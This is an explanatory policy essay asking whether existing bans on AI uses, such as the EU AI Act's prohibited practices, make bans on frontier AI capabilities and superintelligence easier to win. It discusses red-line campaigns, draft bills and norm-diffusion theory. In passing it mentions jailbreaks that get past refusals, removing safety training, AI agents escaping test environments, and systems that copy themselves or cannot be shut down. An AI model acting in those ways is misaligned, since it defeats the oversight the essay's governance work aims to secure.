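# Do existing bans on AI uses make bans on frontier AI capabilities easier to win?

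## What is the difference between banning a use of AI and banning a capability?

Governments have begun to ban some uses of AI. The European Union's 2024 AI Act prohibits a short list of practices, including social scoring, which means rating people on their conduct or character and treating them worse for a low score. Some US cities bar their police from using facial recognition. In 2021, UNESCO's member states adopted a recommendation that rejects social scoring and mass surveillance by AI. A company can obey all these rules and still build an AI system as powerful as it likes.

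Other proposals would limit the capability itself. A US bill by Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar would permanently prohibit superintelligence, roughly AI that exceeds human ability across most cognitive tasks (Cappelletti, 2026, *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*). Campaigners for such limits often cite existing bans, as the Global Call for AI Red Lines does in its *Appel mondial à établir des lignes rouges pour l’IA*. They make the precedent argument, which holds that enacted bans on uses of AI make later bans on AI capabilities more feasible or more likely.

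Critics doubt that we can learn much about capability bans from bans on uses. A ban on social scoring places little burden on AI developers, does not affect armies, and covers conduct that an authority can investigate. A capability ban would take away something that companies and governments badly want, and would depend on tests that nobody has agreed on. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026) summarises the policy writer Anton Leicht's argument that international instruments cannot bind a US government that treats sovereignty over AI development as a strategic imperative. Leicht argues that countries without a leading developer should work on how people deploy the models.

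### Whom each rule binds, and when

A use ban forbids people to apply AI to a stated purpose but leaves the underlying technology lawful. The standard example is the EU's list of prohibited practices. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* repeatedly notes that the Act prohibits practices rather than technologies themselves. A firm may sell face-matching software for unlocking phones, but police may not run such software live on a crowd, with a few exceptions. The rule applies mainly to the person or body using the system, which EU law calls the deployer. The European Commission's *Article 3* distinguishes the deployer from the provider, who develops a system and puts it on the market.

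A use ban can reach the seller too. The EU's list covers marketing a system for a prohibited practice as well as using it, and under the Commission's guidelines of February 2025 providers must hold back systems that are "reasonably likely" to serve one. The ban mostly stops short of the laboratory, because the Act exempts research, testing and development before a system reaches the market. (The guidelines muddy this a little, the Future of Privacy Forum notes, by counting in-house development as a way of putting a system into service.)

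A behaviour red line is a rule about what an AI system itself must never do, even if a user orders it to. In the World Economic Forum's *AI red lines*, the computer scientist Stuart Russell and fellow members of an expert council give the example of an AI agent, a system that carries out tasks with some independence. The agent must not spy through webcams, even if spying would help it with a legitimate request. The user in this example meant no harm, so there might be nobody to punish under a use ban. The duty has to fall on the developer, during design and testing. *AI governance through global red lines can help prevent unacceptable risks*, a post on the AI policy site of the OECD, the intergovernmental economic organisation, says developers should prove in advance, with high confidence, that their systems will not cross the line. The post also concedes that developers probably cannot prove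 this for many current language models.

A capability ban forbids anyone to build or release an AI system that has a specified ability, whatever its users intend. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, by Sanders and Casar, would prohibit any person or entity from developing or deploying a system that matches or exceeds human cognitive performance across a broad range of tasks, or that could easily be modified to do so. A developer could break that law by training such a model, before anyone had used it. Individual offenders would face up to 20 years in prison.

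Milder capability bans apply only at release. The Future Society's *Defining and Governing Unacceptable AI Risks* (2026) records a discussion among 76 experts in London, including a proposal that no publicly deployed system should be able to generate child sexual abuse material. Another idea was to bar the release of any system that proved able to shift people's beliefs on a scale that threatens the autonomy of many users. Under such rules, a company could still keep a model with the forbidden ability as long as it didn't release it. That may be tolerable for a persuasive chatbot, which has little effect on the public before release, but a system that can evade its developer's control may be dangerous even inside the company.

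An AI system can have a capability without using it, just as a locksmith may be able to open any door in the street but never do so. Campaign material tends to treat behaviour and capability as the same thing. The Global Call, for example, describes AI behaviours as "what the AI systems can do". The distinction matters a lot for AI, as the example of biological weapons shows.

### One danger under three rules

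Suppose that someone wants to turn a pathogen into a weapon and asks an AI model for help.

A legislature can punish the person who misuses AI. The U.S. Code's *Prohibitions with respect to biological weapons* (2013) makes it a crime, with a penalty of up to life imprisonment, to knowingly develop, acquire or possess a biological agent for use as a weapon. It also covers attempts and conspiracies. The text does not need to mention AI, and does not, because the offence is the same whether the offender learned the method from a chatbot or a library. A use ban that named AI ("no one may use an AI system to design a biological weapon") would therefore add little. The statute does not cover a developer who did not know that their model had supplied the help.

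The law can also govern the model's answers. The post on the OECD site proposes that AI systems be designed to refuse all requests for help with biological weapons, however they are worded. This binds the developer, and it raises a problem of definition that criminal law avoids. The World Economic Forum council admits that "advising on weapons of mass destruction" is hard to define, because what counts as effective advice depends on the user's intent and background knowledge. A paragraph of virology that is useless to a novice could give a trained biologist the missing step. Another weakness is that a model that refuses may still hold the knowledge, and people regularly find "jailbreaks", prompts that get past a model's safety training. Someone who steals the model, or downloads an openly released one, can also try to train the refusals away.

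The strictest option is to forbid the release of any model that is able to give such help, even if it normally refuses. An inspector would then have to measure how much the model helps, usually through an uplift study, which compares what people achieve with and without it. Schwab and colleagues searched the AI rules and policies of twenty jurisdictions and found uplift testing in only two documents, the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI and a British government institute's account of its own methods. Unlike the other two options, this ban may well also make the model a worse tool for vaccine researchers, because much of the knowledge that helps a weapon-maker helps them too.

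California has come close to the wording of a capability ban without enacting one. *California Senate Bill 53* (2025) lists "expert-level assistance" in creating or releasing a biological weapon among its catastrophic risks, where a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or do more than a billion dollars of damage. The definition excludes information that is publicly available elsewhere in much the same form. Large developers must publish a safety framework, assess their models against it and report serious incidents, but those that do all this may release their models.

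### Frontier models and the missing purpose

Advocates of capability bans worry about frontier models, which are general-purpose AI models at or near the most capable of their time. A model is general-purpose if it can do many kinds of task, however well or badly it does them, so many general-purpose models are far from the frontier.

Lawmakers have had trouble turning "most capable" into a test, so they use computing power instead. California counts a model as frontier if its developer used more than 10^26 computing operations to train it. The EU presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" above 10^25, a tenth of that. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) explains that regulating by capability would be more direct, but developers often learn what a model can do only after training it, or even after releasing it. A ban that applies at release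 can wait for test results, but a ban on training must rely on something the developer knows beforehand. The best available measure is computing power, which is an imperfect proxy for capability.

The proxy also becomes outdated as training methods change. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) notes that earlier thresholds failed to capture "reasoning" models, which owe much of their skill to a further round of training after the original one. California's lawmakers included later training in the count, and from 2027 a state department must review the definition every year. Leading companies have tried to use capability itself as the test. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) describes how Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each set capability thresholds in their safety frameworks, at which stronger security and deployment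 controls apply. These are the companies' own rules, and reaching a threshold is mostly a reason to add safeguards, not to give up the model.

Use bans meet a different obstacle in general-purpose models. Product law usually starts from what a product is for, which the AI Act calls its "intended purpose", meaning the use the provider sets out in its instructions, sales material and technical documents. An official can find the purpose of a facial recognition camera in its brochure. A general-purpose model, however, can both draft contracts and debug software, and other firms build products on it that its developer never thought of. CEE Legal Matters, a legal news outlet, describes one reading of the Act on which most responsibilities should therefore pass from the provider to the deployer. Legislators can still forbid particular uses of such a system, and the Commission's guidelines apply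 the EU's prohibitions to general-purpose systems. But each prohibition covers one use and leaves the model just as able to serve all the others.

Opponents of frontier regulation think governments should regulate uses of AI and leave the technology alone. *From Turing to Tomorrow* (2025), a study of British AI policy, answers that developers are better placed than their customers to judge what a model can do. It compares AI to medicines, where the manufacturer must show that a drug is safe enough to sell, the doctor must prescribe it properly, and the patient may not sell it on. The comparison seems right, and it means that rules on use and rules on the product can coexist, but it doesn't settle whether winning rules on use makes rules on the product easier to win. Some US legislators want to separate the two. A House draft bill would stop states from passing laws aimed at model development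 while leaving them free to regulate use (Rozen, *US House lawmakers release draft bill to regulate AI*, 2026).

### Four meanings of "precedent"

Campaigners who call an existing ban a precedent may be making any of four claims, and evidence for one can provide no support for another.

A single enacted ban on an AI use shows that governments are willing to prohibit something in AI. It is stronger evidence if it is binding and has stopped someone who wanted to continue. The EU's list of prohibited uses only partly met that standard in early 2026. It was binding, but a year after the prohibitions took effect, the Future of Privacy Forum knew of no announced enforcement action under them. The evidence would also be stronger if the banned use were valuable to companies or armies, as frontier capabilities are.

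An existing ban can also give legislators text to copy, since drafting is hard and they borrow definitions and penalties from each other. Evidence of this would be shared wording, or a capability ban made by amending a use ban. So far there is little for a drafter to borrow. Of the 127 prohibitions that Schwab and colleagues found, 90 concern a use, 24 a capability and 13 a harmful outcome. About half of the use bans are in binding law, compared with a fifth of the capability bans, and none of the 127 specifies a capability threshold at which it takes effect. Legislators have also borrowed more from rules about uses. Several jurisdictions adopted the EU's category of high-risk systems, which depends on how a system is applied, but none adopted its category of general-purpose models by name. The count omits the United States, China and everything military, so it doesn't cover the places where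 most frontier models come from.

Precedent can also work as a norm that spreads, where states adopt a rule largely because others have. Political scientists call the rapid stage of this a norm cascade. A long list of countries with similar bans is weak evidence that a norm has spread, since each may have reacted separately to the same scandal. Quick adoption by governments under little pressure at home, with officials citing foreign examples, would be better evidence. For the precedent argument to work, the norm must also widen as it spreads, from "do not score citizens" to "do not build this". The rules Schwab and colleagues found on loss of control, the danger that people can no longer correct or stop an AI system, seem more like separate responses to a shared worry than a spreading norm. An Australian state has limits on self-replication, India's guidelines call for human approval of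 critical autonomous actions, and the Emirati and EU texts each take a different approach, with no two of the four sharing a threshold or a trigger.

Finally, a ban may create offices and give people experience that can be used to pursue the next one. Evidence of this would be the same organisations and legislators backing both bans, or a regulator that starts with uses and later gains power over capabilities. The skills do not transfer automatically, because enforcing a use ban means investigating conduct, while enforcing a capability ban means testing a model before release and having the authority to block it. Eleven of the twenty jurisdictions have a body that evaluates AI, but only the EU's AI Office can act on what it finds. Even in the EU, national authorities are mainly responsible for policing the prohibited practices. In Ireland's draft law, these authorities include the central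 bank and the workplace relations commission.

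## How do campaigns for AI red lines use existing bans as precedent?

The fullest version of the precedent argument is in the *Global Call for AI Red Lines*, run by two non-profits, the French Center for AI Safety (CeSIA) and The Future Society. Maria Ressa, a journalist and Nobel peace laureate, announced it at the United Nations in September 2025 (launch release, Global Call for AI Red Lines, 2025). The text, only a few paragraphs long, asks governments to agree on international red lines for AI by the end of 2026 and make them "operational, with robust enforcement mechanisms".

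More than 300 prominent people and 90 organisations have signed, including 15 winners of a Nobel Prize or the Turing Award, computing's highest honour. Some work for companies that a red line would bind, such as Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, and Jason Clinton, Anthropic's head of information security. The Chinese developer Z.ai signed as an organisation. Other signatories have written AI law. Brando Benifei co-led the European Parliament's work on the AI Act, and the state senator Scott Wiener wrote California's AI safety legislation.

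### The red lines on offer

The organisers do not endorse any particular red line and want scientists and diplomats to settle the definitions. But they give examples, which they divide into uses and behaviours.

The six uses are AI control of nuclear launches, weapons that kill without meaningful human control, social scoring and mass surveillance, AI systems posing as humans, child sexual abuse material and hidden manipulation of children, and manipulation of large populations by systems more persuasive than human experts. The four behaviours concern AI agents that could disrupt critical infrastructure through cyberattacks, systems that help people make weapons of mass destruction, systems that can copy or significantly improve themselves without authorisation, and systems that nobody can immediately shut down if people lose control of them.

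The campaign says these last four rules are about behaviour, but as worded they are closer to capability bans, because a developer could break the rule on self-copying with a model that had never copied itself.

After some of the examples, the organisers note in brackets who already agrees. They name the United States and China for the nuclear rule, and all 193 UNESCO member states for the surveillance rule. For the self-copying rule they name "high-level Chinese and US Scientists", and for the shutdown rule the Universal Guidelines for AI, a 2018 document backed by hundreds of experts and dozens of civil society groups. The precedent argument therefore starts from limits on use that governments support and has to justify limits on capability, where the named support comes from experts.

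Neither list includes superintelligence.

### What the campaign cites

Two questions in the campaign's FAQ deal with precedent. One asks whether international red lines are even possible, and the organisers answer mostly with older treaties. They say the Non-Proliferation Treaty and the Biological Weapons Convention, both from the Cold War, prove that rivals can cooperate despite mutual distrust. The Chemical Weapons Convention created an inspectorate that has overseen the destruction of more than 72,000 tonnes of declared weapons. The organisers also cite the Montreal Protocol on ozone-depleting substances and the UN's 2005 declaration on human cloning. They use the treaties banning landmines and nuclear weapons to show that middle powers can write binding rules even when the largest military powers refuse to join.

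The biological and chemical weapons conventions are better precedents for a capability ban than any rule on social scoring, because they forbid states to develop and hold a weapon as well as to use it. But the Biological Weapons Convention has no inspection system, and the Soviet Union greatly expanded a secret weapons programme after signing it. The landmine and nuclear ban treaties bind only the states that joined, and a similar treaty on frontier models would do little without the United States and China, where most of the leading developers are. The chemical convention looks like the most useful precedent because the major powers joined it and it has inspectors, but those inspectors had declared stockpiles to count, and frontier AI may have no equivalent.

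The other question is "Are we starting from scratch?" Here the organisers answer no, and turn to rules and pledges about AI itself.

| Precedent the campaign cites | Who agreed to it | What it limits |
|---|---|---|
| UNESCO recommendation, 2021 | 193 member states | Uses: social scoring and mass surveillance |
| EU AI Act, 2024 | The European Union | Uses: a list of prohibited practices |
| Council of Europe convention on AI, 2024 | The states that join it | No named use or capability; AI must be compatible with human rights, democracy and the rule of law |
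| US-China statement, 2024 | The two heads of state | One use: decisions over nuclear weapons |
| Universal Guidelines for AI, 2018 | Experts and civil society groups | Systems that people can no longer control |
| Beijing statement on AI safety, 2024 | Leading scientists | Systems that copy themselves or evolve without human oversight |
| Seoul commitments, 2024 | AI companies | Severe risks above thresholds that the companies set |

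No government on this list has accepted a limit on what an AI system may be able to do. The organisers also cite the Trump administration's AI Action Plan because it calls for better ways to evaluate AI. They hope to base thresholds on those evaluations, but calling for better evaluations is far from setting a threshold. They say the Council of Europe convention, the only AI treaty on the list, "does not regulate technology".

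The company pledges come closest to capability bans. At a summit in Seoul in 2024, leading developers promised to define thresholds at which severe risks from a model would be intolerable "unless adequately mitigated". The FAQ quotes OpenAI's safety framework, which requires the company to halt further development if a model passes a critical level of skill at cyberattacks, until it has specified adequate safeguards. A law with the same requirement would be a capability ban.

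Participants at The Future Society's London meeting in December 2025 also suggested that regulators could start by checking whether companies keep to their own frameworks. Legislators would not have to invent a threshold, and a company would find it awkward to call its own limit unreasonable. However, companies can rewrite their frameworks, and a company that expects a regulator to enforce its limit has a reason to set that limit high or to replace a promise to stop with a promise to take care.

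The campaign also cites Anthropic's refusal in early 2026 to drop its restrictions on mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons from a $200 million contract with the US Department of War. This is good evidence that at least one developer will hold to a limit at some cost. But the limit applied to uses, and Anthropic remained free to build the most capable models it could.

### What became of the deadline

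The organisers had outlined a plan for reaching agreement on red lines through the end of 2026. States could endorse some first red lines at India's AI summit in February, and a UN dialogue in Geneva could produce a clearer list in July. By December, either the General Assembly would invite negotiations or a group of willing governments would launch them. Even if the whole plan had worked, treaty talks would only have been starting at the end of the year. The Call had asked for red lines to be in operation by then, so the organisers seem to have expected less than they demanded.

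Campaigners held six workshops in five countries in the first six months and spoke to diplomats from more than twenty. Senior UN officials took up the phrase "red lines" in 2026. Stanciuc (2026), in *UN rights chief calls for international red lines on AI*, reported on 7 September that Volker Türk, the UN human rights chief, had asked the countries that host AI development to agree on red lines. The secretary-general, António Guterres, also listed red lines among the priorities in a speech published by the UN.

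Transformer's *Nobel laureates and AI developers call for ‘red lines’ on AI* warned at the launch that the US government's lack of support would make agreement difficult. The government still did not support the call a year later, when the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI asked the UN Security Council for international safeguards. Borenstein and Peltz (2026), in *Heads of AI firms tell UN Security Council*, report that Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, replied that worries about control were no reason to pause AI or constrain it with a "new global governance structure".

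By early December 2026 governments had not agreed on the red lines, and they will almost certainly miss the deadline. On 30 November the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, was still telling MPs that the day should mark "the start of a new conversation about AI" (Byrne 2026, *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham*). His government plans to pursue the subject through its 2027 presidency of the G20 group of large economies.

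The organisers had changed their emphasis by then. On 24 September, CeSIA and The Future Society joined AI Safety Connect, a group that brings diplomats and AI experts together, in a new appeal, the *Statement on RSI 2026* (2026). RSI stands for recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build more capable AI systems with little or no human involvement. The signatories want governments to limit it until developers can do it safely.

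Campaigners for AI red lines would begin with the limits that companies have already set for themselves. They point out that each company now chooses its own limit, measures its own models and judges the result. They want governments to turn these private limits into one threshold that outsiders can verify. An independent authority would make developers show that their most capable systems meet safety requirements, including systems they never release. Auditors would choose their own tests and publish their findings, and governments would prepare ways to shut systems down in a crisis.

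The appeal mentions the Global Call and its deadline, but not UNESCO, the EU AI Act or any other ban on a use of AI. It cites the companies' own warnings, Türk, and a statement calling for AI to remain under human control, which more than 27 heads of state and government had signed that week. A one-page appeal has to leave things out, so the omission may mean little. Still, when the same organisers narrowed their demand to a limit on capability, they chose precedents about capability and control. A threshold will also be hard to set. Participants at the London meeting observed that AI already helps to improve AI, so any limit on how much it may do so will look arbitrary to some people.

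### What advocates of a superintelligence ban cite

Other campaigns want to prohibit superintelligence outright. The best-known example is an October 2025 statement by the Future of Life Institute, a think tank concerned with extreme risks from technology. Des Browne, a former British defence secretary who describes the statement in RUSI's *The Case for Banning Superintelligent AI, Before It's Too Late*, signed it along with more than 800 other prominent figures, including the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio. The signatories want a prohibition until scientists agree that superintelligence can be developed safely and the public widely consents. The statement is a few lines long and does not cite any earlier ban.

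The institute's later demands do not rest on use bans either. In *We must pressure AI companies*, Brakel (2026) wants countries to invest in hardware that could verify a future deal between the United States and China, and to press companies to limit recursive self-improvement immediately. On this view, the main thing missing is a way to check compliance.

In the United States, Sanders and Casar announced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act on 3 September 2026 but did not introduce it that day. The Washington Examiner's *Bernie Sanders introduces bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026) reported that Sanders had introduced it, but the senator's own release that day, Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders' *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, calls it "forthcoming legislation". Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) noted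 that the sponsors had not yet released the full text. They unveiled the bill itself on 23 September, as the Associated Press reported in *‘It doesn’t take a genius to say, 'slow it down''* (2026).

Sanders and Casar base their case on recent incidents and the companies' promises. Their release cites Meta's statement that it would "stop development", OpenAI's that it would "halt further development", and Anthropic's 2023 promise to pause if its models outgrew its safeguards. They accuse all three companies of doing nothing meaningful to keep these promises, and present the bill as a way to make the companies keep them. They compare the bill's prison terms to existing penalties for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons, and companies would face a "corporate death penalty". Neither the release nor the official summary mentions an existing ban on any use of AI.

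ControlAI, a campaign group that warns of extinction from superintelligence, drafted the British bill with help from Daniel Greenberg, a parliamentary lawyer. The Labour MP Alex Sobel presented it on 8 September 2026. More than 70 MPs and peers then wrote to the prime minister in support, but the government called the bill the wrong approach (Stan, 2026, *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no*). Ministers were open to narrower measures on national security (Figueiredo, 2026, *UK govt won't back ban on superintelligent AI*). Private members' bills like Sobel's very rarely become law (Pinsent Masons, *Lawmakers seek ban on ‘superintelligent’ AI*).

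ControlAI's draft *Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill* shows what a capability ban might look like. It defines superintelligence as a system that can seriously damage British security because it can neutralise or get round the armed forces, the government, the intelligence services or the police. Ministers would also have to regulate four "precursor skills": cyberattack, manipulating people, acquiring money and developing dangerous technologies. Developers would have to take precautions against making their systems materially better at any of these. The draft forbids automated AI research outright. An individual who developed superintelligence, or recklessly risked doing so, could go to prison for life, and a company could be fined £18 million or 10% of its worldwide turnover, whichever was greater. The ban would apply to the government as well as private companies.

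The draft does not refer to any ban on a use of AI, and its language has other origins. Its "challenge inspections" share their name with a procedure in the Chemical Weapons Convention, and its maximum fine closely matches the one in Britain's Online Safety Act, a 2023 law on internet platforms. Company promises, which are very important to Sanders and Casar, matter little in the draft, because a developer could not use compliance with a voluntary code as a defense.

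In a Commons speech about sovereignty, reported by Pinsent Masons, Sobel told MPs that superintelligence would be "a rogue power stationed inside our data centres". ControlAI's *UK AI Kill Switch Amendment* records Sobel saying on another occasion that the harm from superintelligent AI could rival that of a nuclear strike. Browne develops the nuclear comparison at length, arguing that a nuclear weapon is an instrument that cannot copy itself or resist being switched off, yet the world has avoided nuclear disaster only through statecraft and luck. No state gains from a technology that nobody can control, so all states should in principle be able to agree to prohibit it.

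This argument is about the size of the danger, and it is a rather discouraging precedent for a ban. Scientists also warned about nuclear weapons, and several states built them anyway. The treaties came afterwards, and the Non-Proliferation Treaty let five states keep their weapons. In a House of Lords debate (Hansard, 2026), Lord Hunt of Kings Heath, whom ControlAI supported, chose a gentler model, Britain's framework for embryo research, which grew out of a committee chaired by the philosopher Mary Warnock.

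Campaigners for the strictest bans make surprisingly little use of existing ones. One reason may be that an American sponsor would gain few votes by praising an EU law. Transformer's report on the Global Call quotes the Republican senator Ted Cruz, who wanted Congress to "counter excessive foreign regulation". A deeper reason is probably that use bans treat AI as a tool that people may misuse, whereas Sobel told the Commons that superintelligence would be "an entity in its own right" and not a tool. Citing use bans as precedent weakens the claim that superintelligence is a different sort of thing.

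### The argument in steps

Campaigners rarely set the precedent argument out in full. A fair version would be:

1. Governments have prohibited some uses of AI because they judged the harm unacceptable.
2. Some AI capabilities threaten harm that is at least as bad.
3. The conditions that let governments ban those uses also hold for capabilities, or the use bans help to create them.
4. So the existing use bans make capability bans more feasible or more likely.

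Governments have banned some uses of AI, as the campaign claims, but the campaign sometimes overstates this. It is a stretch to say that 193 states have adopted a prohibition, because UNESCO's members adopted a non-binding recommendation. Campaigners spend most of their effort on their second claim, about harm, citing reports of AI agents escaping their test environments and warnings from the people who build them. A critic can accept both claims and still reject the campaign's conclusion.

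The main disagreement is about the conditions under which states would accept red lines. The organisers of the Global Call argue that red lines are the "lowest common denominator", the least that rival states can agree on, since none of them wants a disaster that crosses borders. But states can agree that a disaster would be bad more easily than they can give up a technology that might cause one. Participants in The Future Society's London meeting expected governments and companies to cite national security to oppose limits on AI self-improvement, and thought that no universal limit was possible without coordination between the United States and China. The EU was able to ban social scoring on its own territory without such coordination.

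The third step also contains two alternatives that need different evidence. The use bans are a *sign* that capability bans are feasible if the same conditions already hold, and a *cause* if they help create those conditions. We can use probability theory to test how good a sign they are.

### How much a use ban tells us

Bayes' rule gives the probability of a claim after new evidence. It combines how likely the claim seemed beforehand (the prior) with how likely the evidence would be if the claim were true and if it were false. Let F stand for "capability bans are politically feasible" and U for "governments pass use bans". The numbers that follow are illustrative.

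Suppose we start out giving F a probability of 10%. If capability bans are feasible, governments are evidently willing to restrict AI, so they would very probably pass use bans too, say with probability 0.9. But use bans are cheap, and governments would probably pass them even in a world where capability bans were hopeless, say with probability 0.8. Then:

P(F given U) = (0.9 × 0.1) / (0.9 × 0.1 + 0.8 × 0.9) = 0.09 / 0.81 ≈ 0.11

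Learning that use bans passed should raise our estimate from 10% to about 11%. The bans support the campaigners' argument, but only weakly, because we expected use bans to pass either way.

How much a use ban should raise the probability that capability bans are feasible depends on the ratio of the two likelihoods, here 0.9 to 0.8. Raising that probability from 10% to 50% would require a ratio of 9 to 1, meaning that use bans would have to be nine times as likely where capability bans are feasible as where they are not. That is hard to believe of a ban as easy to adopt as the one on social scoring.

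Even a long list of bans raises the probability only modestly. Five independent bans, each as informative as the one above, would raise it from 10% to about 17%. Real bans are not independent, since the same scandals and often the same campaigners led to several of them, so the true figure would be lower.

A ban on something a state wanted would be much stronger evidence that capability bans are feasible. Suppose a major power accepted a binding and verified limit on an AI system that its armed forces wanted. We might give this a probability of 0.3 if capability bans are feasible and 0.05 if they are not. A 10% prior that they are feasible would then rise to 40%, even though the event was unlikely in both cases. Anthropic's refusal over its defence contract is informative for the same reason, although it concerns a company.

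Defenders of the precedent argument can dispute the 0.8. Someone who believes that governments almost never restrict a new technology would put it much lower, and should therefore treat the passage of use bans as stronger evidence. The FAQ seems to be written for readers like this, who doubt that states can agree on anything about AI. The use bans also ruled out the possibility that governments can't prohibit even the easy things. If governments had tried to pass them and failed, the estimate would have fallen from 10% to about 5% under the same assumptions.

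### The campaigners' best reply

Campaigners can accept all these numbers and still object that the calculation treats a use ban only as a sign of what governments were already willing to do. Their main point is that a ban may also change what governments do next, through the texts, norms and allies it produces. The FAQ can be read this way, since it aims to "build upon the principles and precedents" that exist.

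Suppose, again only for illustration, that the experience of passing use bans raises the chance of a capability ban from 10% to 15%. The calculation above using Bayes' rule doesn't capture this effect, because it measures what an observer should learn from the use bans, while campaigners claim that a capability ban would be less likely without them.

The evidence for this reply is uneven so far, and it is weakest for texts. The superintelligence bills take their comparisons and wording from nuclear law, arms inspections, internet regulation and company frameworks. The closest thing to a reusable threshold comes from the Seoul commitments, which already concern capabilities rather than uses.

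Norms have been somewhat more useful as precedent. Governments rejected social scoring and mass surveillance on human rights grounds, and in September 2026 Türk, the UN human rights chief, told the Human Rights Council that AI which escapes its testing environment is "too powerful". He was judging a capability, though he usually speaks about what governments and companies do to people. UNESCO, whose recommendation deals largely with uses, now has a civil society group working on red lines for both uses and capabilities. The speeches have not yet led to rules, however, and Türk may have been responding more to the summer's incidents than to any earlier ban.

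Of the ways existing bans might help campaigners, gaining allies has the most evidence. Benifei helped write the EU AI Act's list of prohibited practices, then signed a call for red lines that covers self-copying AI and systems that nobody can shut down. Sergey Lagodinsky, who worked on the Act for the Greens, signed it too. The Act may have given them the confidence to ask for more, or they may have worked on it because AI already worried them, in which case they would have signed anyway.

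## How could one ban make another easier to pass?

Scholars of international politics, law and climate policy have studied how one rule can lead to another, mostly without considering AI. They explain more precisely than AI campaigners usually do what the first rule has to change before it can help the second.

### How a norm spreads

The political scientists Martha Finnemore and Kathryn Sikkink set out the standard account of how norms, or shared standards of how states ought to behave, take hold. They published it in 1998 and called it the norm life cycle. In the first stage, emergence, campaigners or "norm entrepreneurs" promote a new norm. Henry Dunant, for example, was at the battle of Solferino in 1859 and helped to found what became the Red Cross. He and his colleagues then had to persuade commanders to stop treating captured medics as spoils of war. Governments seldom adopt a norm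 at this stage unless people at home are pressing for it.

Once enough states have adopted the norm, it reaches a tipping point and a cascade begins. Other governments then adopt it even without pressure from their own citizens, because they want to look legitimate, fit in with their peers or think well of themselves. If the cascade completes, states internalise the norm and stop arguing about it, just as few people today debate whether women should vote.

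Finnemore and Sikkink suggest that norms rarely reach a tipping point before about a third of the world's states have adopted them. Women's suffrage and the ban on landmines both tipped at roughly that level. Twenty states had accepted women's suffrage by 1930, more than eighty years after the first big American convention on women's rights, and about 48 more followed in the next twenty years. The landmine ban moved much faster. About 60 states supported it by May 1997, and 122 signed the treaty that December, according to Global Rift's *The Ottawa Treaty at 29* (2026). Finnemore and Sikkink called the pattern tentative and admitted that nobody could explain why norms tip or predict when. Both examples are also successes, and a norm that stalled at 40% of states would be easy to overlook.

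Some states are critical to a norm, meaning that their absence would defeat its purpose. A country that neither made nor used landmines could not be critical to banning them. Britain and France did make them, and their decision in mid-1997 to support the treaty probably helped set off the cascade. A state's moral standing can matter too, as South Africa's did under Nelson Mandela.

### How close AI bans are to a third

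The United Nations has 193 members, so the threshold of a third is about 65 states. The AI Act places a binding ban on some uses of AI in 27 states. Kazakhstan and Vietnam have passed AI laws that list forbidden practices, and Britain, China, South Korea and the United States forbid some kinds of deepfake (realistic fake images, video or audio). That makes 33 states, and a thorough search would probably bring the total to around 40, depending on how narrow a rule counts. Use bans are therefore somewhat more than halfway to the threshold.

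This count is generous, because a single law covers the EU's 27 members and the theory is about governments that follow one another. Counting the EU once leaves seven decisions among the states named above. ARTICLE 19 (2024), a group that defends freedom of expression, found that very few legislatures had enacted any AI red line, and that most of the examples were American cities. Counting UNESCO's recommendation would bring adoption of the norm to 100%, but the recommendation is not binding.

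No state appears to have a capability ban in force, meaning a law that forbids anyone to build or release a frontier model above a stated level of ability. The British and American superintelligence bills have not passed. The capability rules that Schwab and colleagues found do not count as bans here because none sets a threshold.

Even if 65 countries banned a capability, the bans might achieve little. A landmine ban works country by country, because a state that stops laying mines makes its own fields safer even if others don't join. Bans on AI uses, such as the EU's ban on social scoring, work in the same way. But if the danger is a model that escapes human control or helps someone make a pathogen, a model trained in California or Hangzhou threatens people in every country that has banned it. The United States and China are critical states in the strictest sense, because 150 others could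 adopt the norm without achieving its purpose.

The Dutch and Taiwanese governments could help to enforce a ban that the US or Chinese government wanted, because companies in their countries make the machines and chips that frontier training depends on. Taiwan would not appear in the count because it is not a UN member.

### Attaching a new norm to an old one

Campaigners can shorten the early stage by linking their cause to a norm that people already accept. Richard Price, who studied the taboo on chemical weapons and the 1990s campaign against landmines, calls this grafting. Opponents of poison gas could appeal to a much older revulsion at poison, which the laws of war already prohibited. Opponents of landmines appealed to the rule that soldiers must not attack civilians indiscriminately. People already agreed that killing farmers was wrong, so the campaigners only had to show that a farmer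 could set off a mine as easily as a soldier could.

Bans on AI uses fit easily into human rights law. ARTICLE 19 identifies three main arguments for them: that the technology violates human rights, that it gives institutions too much power over individuals, and that it is inaccurate. Campaigners for a capability ban could reuse the argument about power, since whoever controlled a superintelligence might dominate everyone else. The argument about accuracy works against a capability ban, because people fear that a frontier model may work too well, whereas they object to a face-matching camera when it picks out the wrong suspect. Even for use bans, ARTICLE 19 warns campaigners not to rely on inaccuracy alone, because better software would remove the objection.

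Rules against manipulation look like a more promising precedent. In these rules, a system's power over people is already part of the danger, so a legislator who accepts them might also accept a limit on how persuasive a released model can be. For the other capabilities that worry campaigners, such as self-copying and help with weapons, the older norms are in arms control and product safety. The superintelligence bills take much from nuclear law and arms inspections, which suggests that their drafters reached the same conclusion.

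### Slippery slopes

Campaigners who hope one ban will lead to another are hoping for what lawyers call a slippery slope. Volokh (2003), in *The Mechanisms of the Slippery Slope*, defines this as any case where decision A, which you might like, makes it materially more likely that others will bring about decision B, which you oppose. He wrote partly for people who want to avoid B, but campaigners who want B can use the same analysis.

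He concedes to the sceptics that if voters were fully rational, had unlimited time and had simple preferences (the further a policy is from their favourite, the less they like it), passing A would not change how many of them want B. A slippery slope can therefore occur only if at least one of these assumptions fails.

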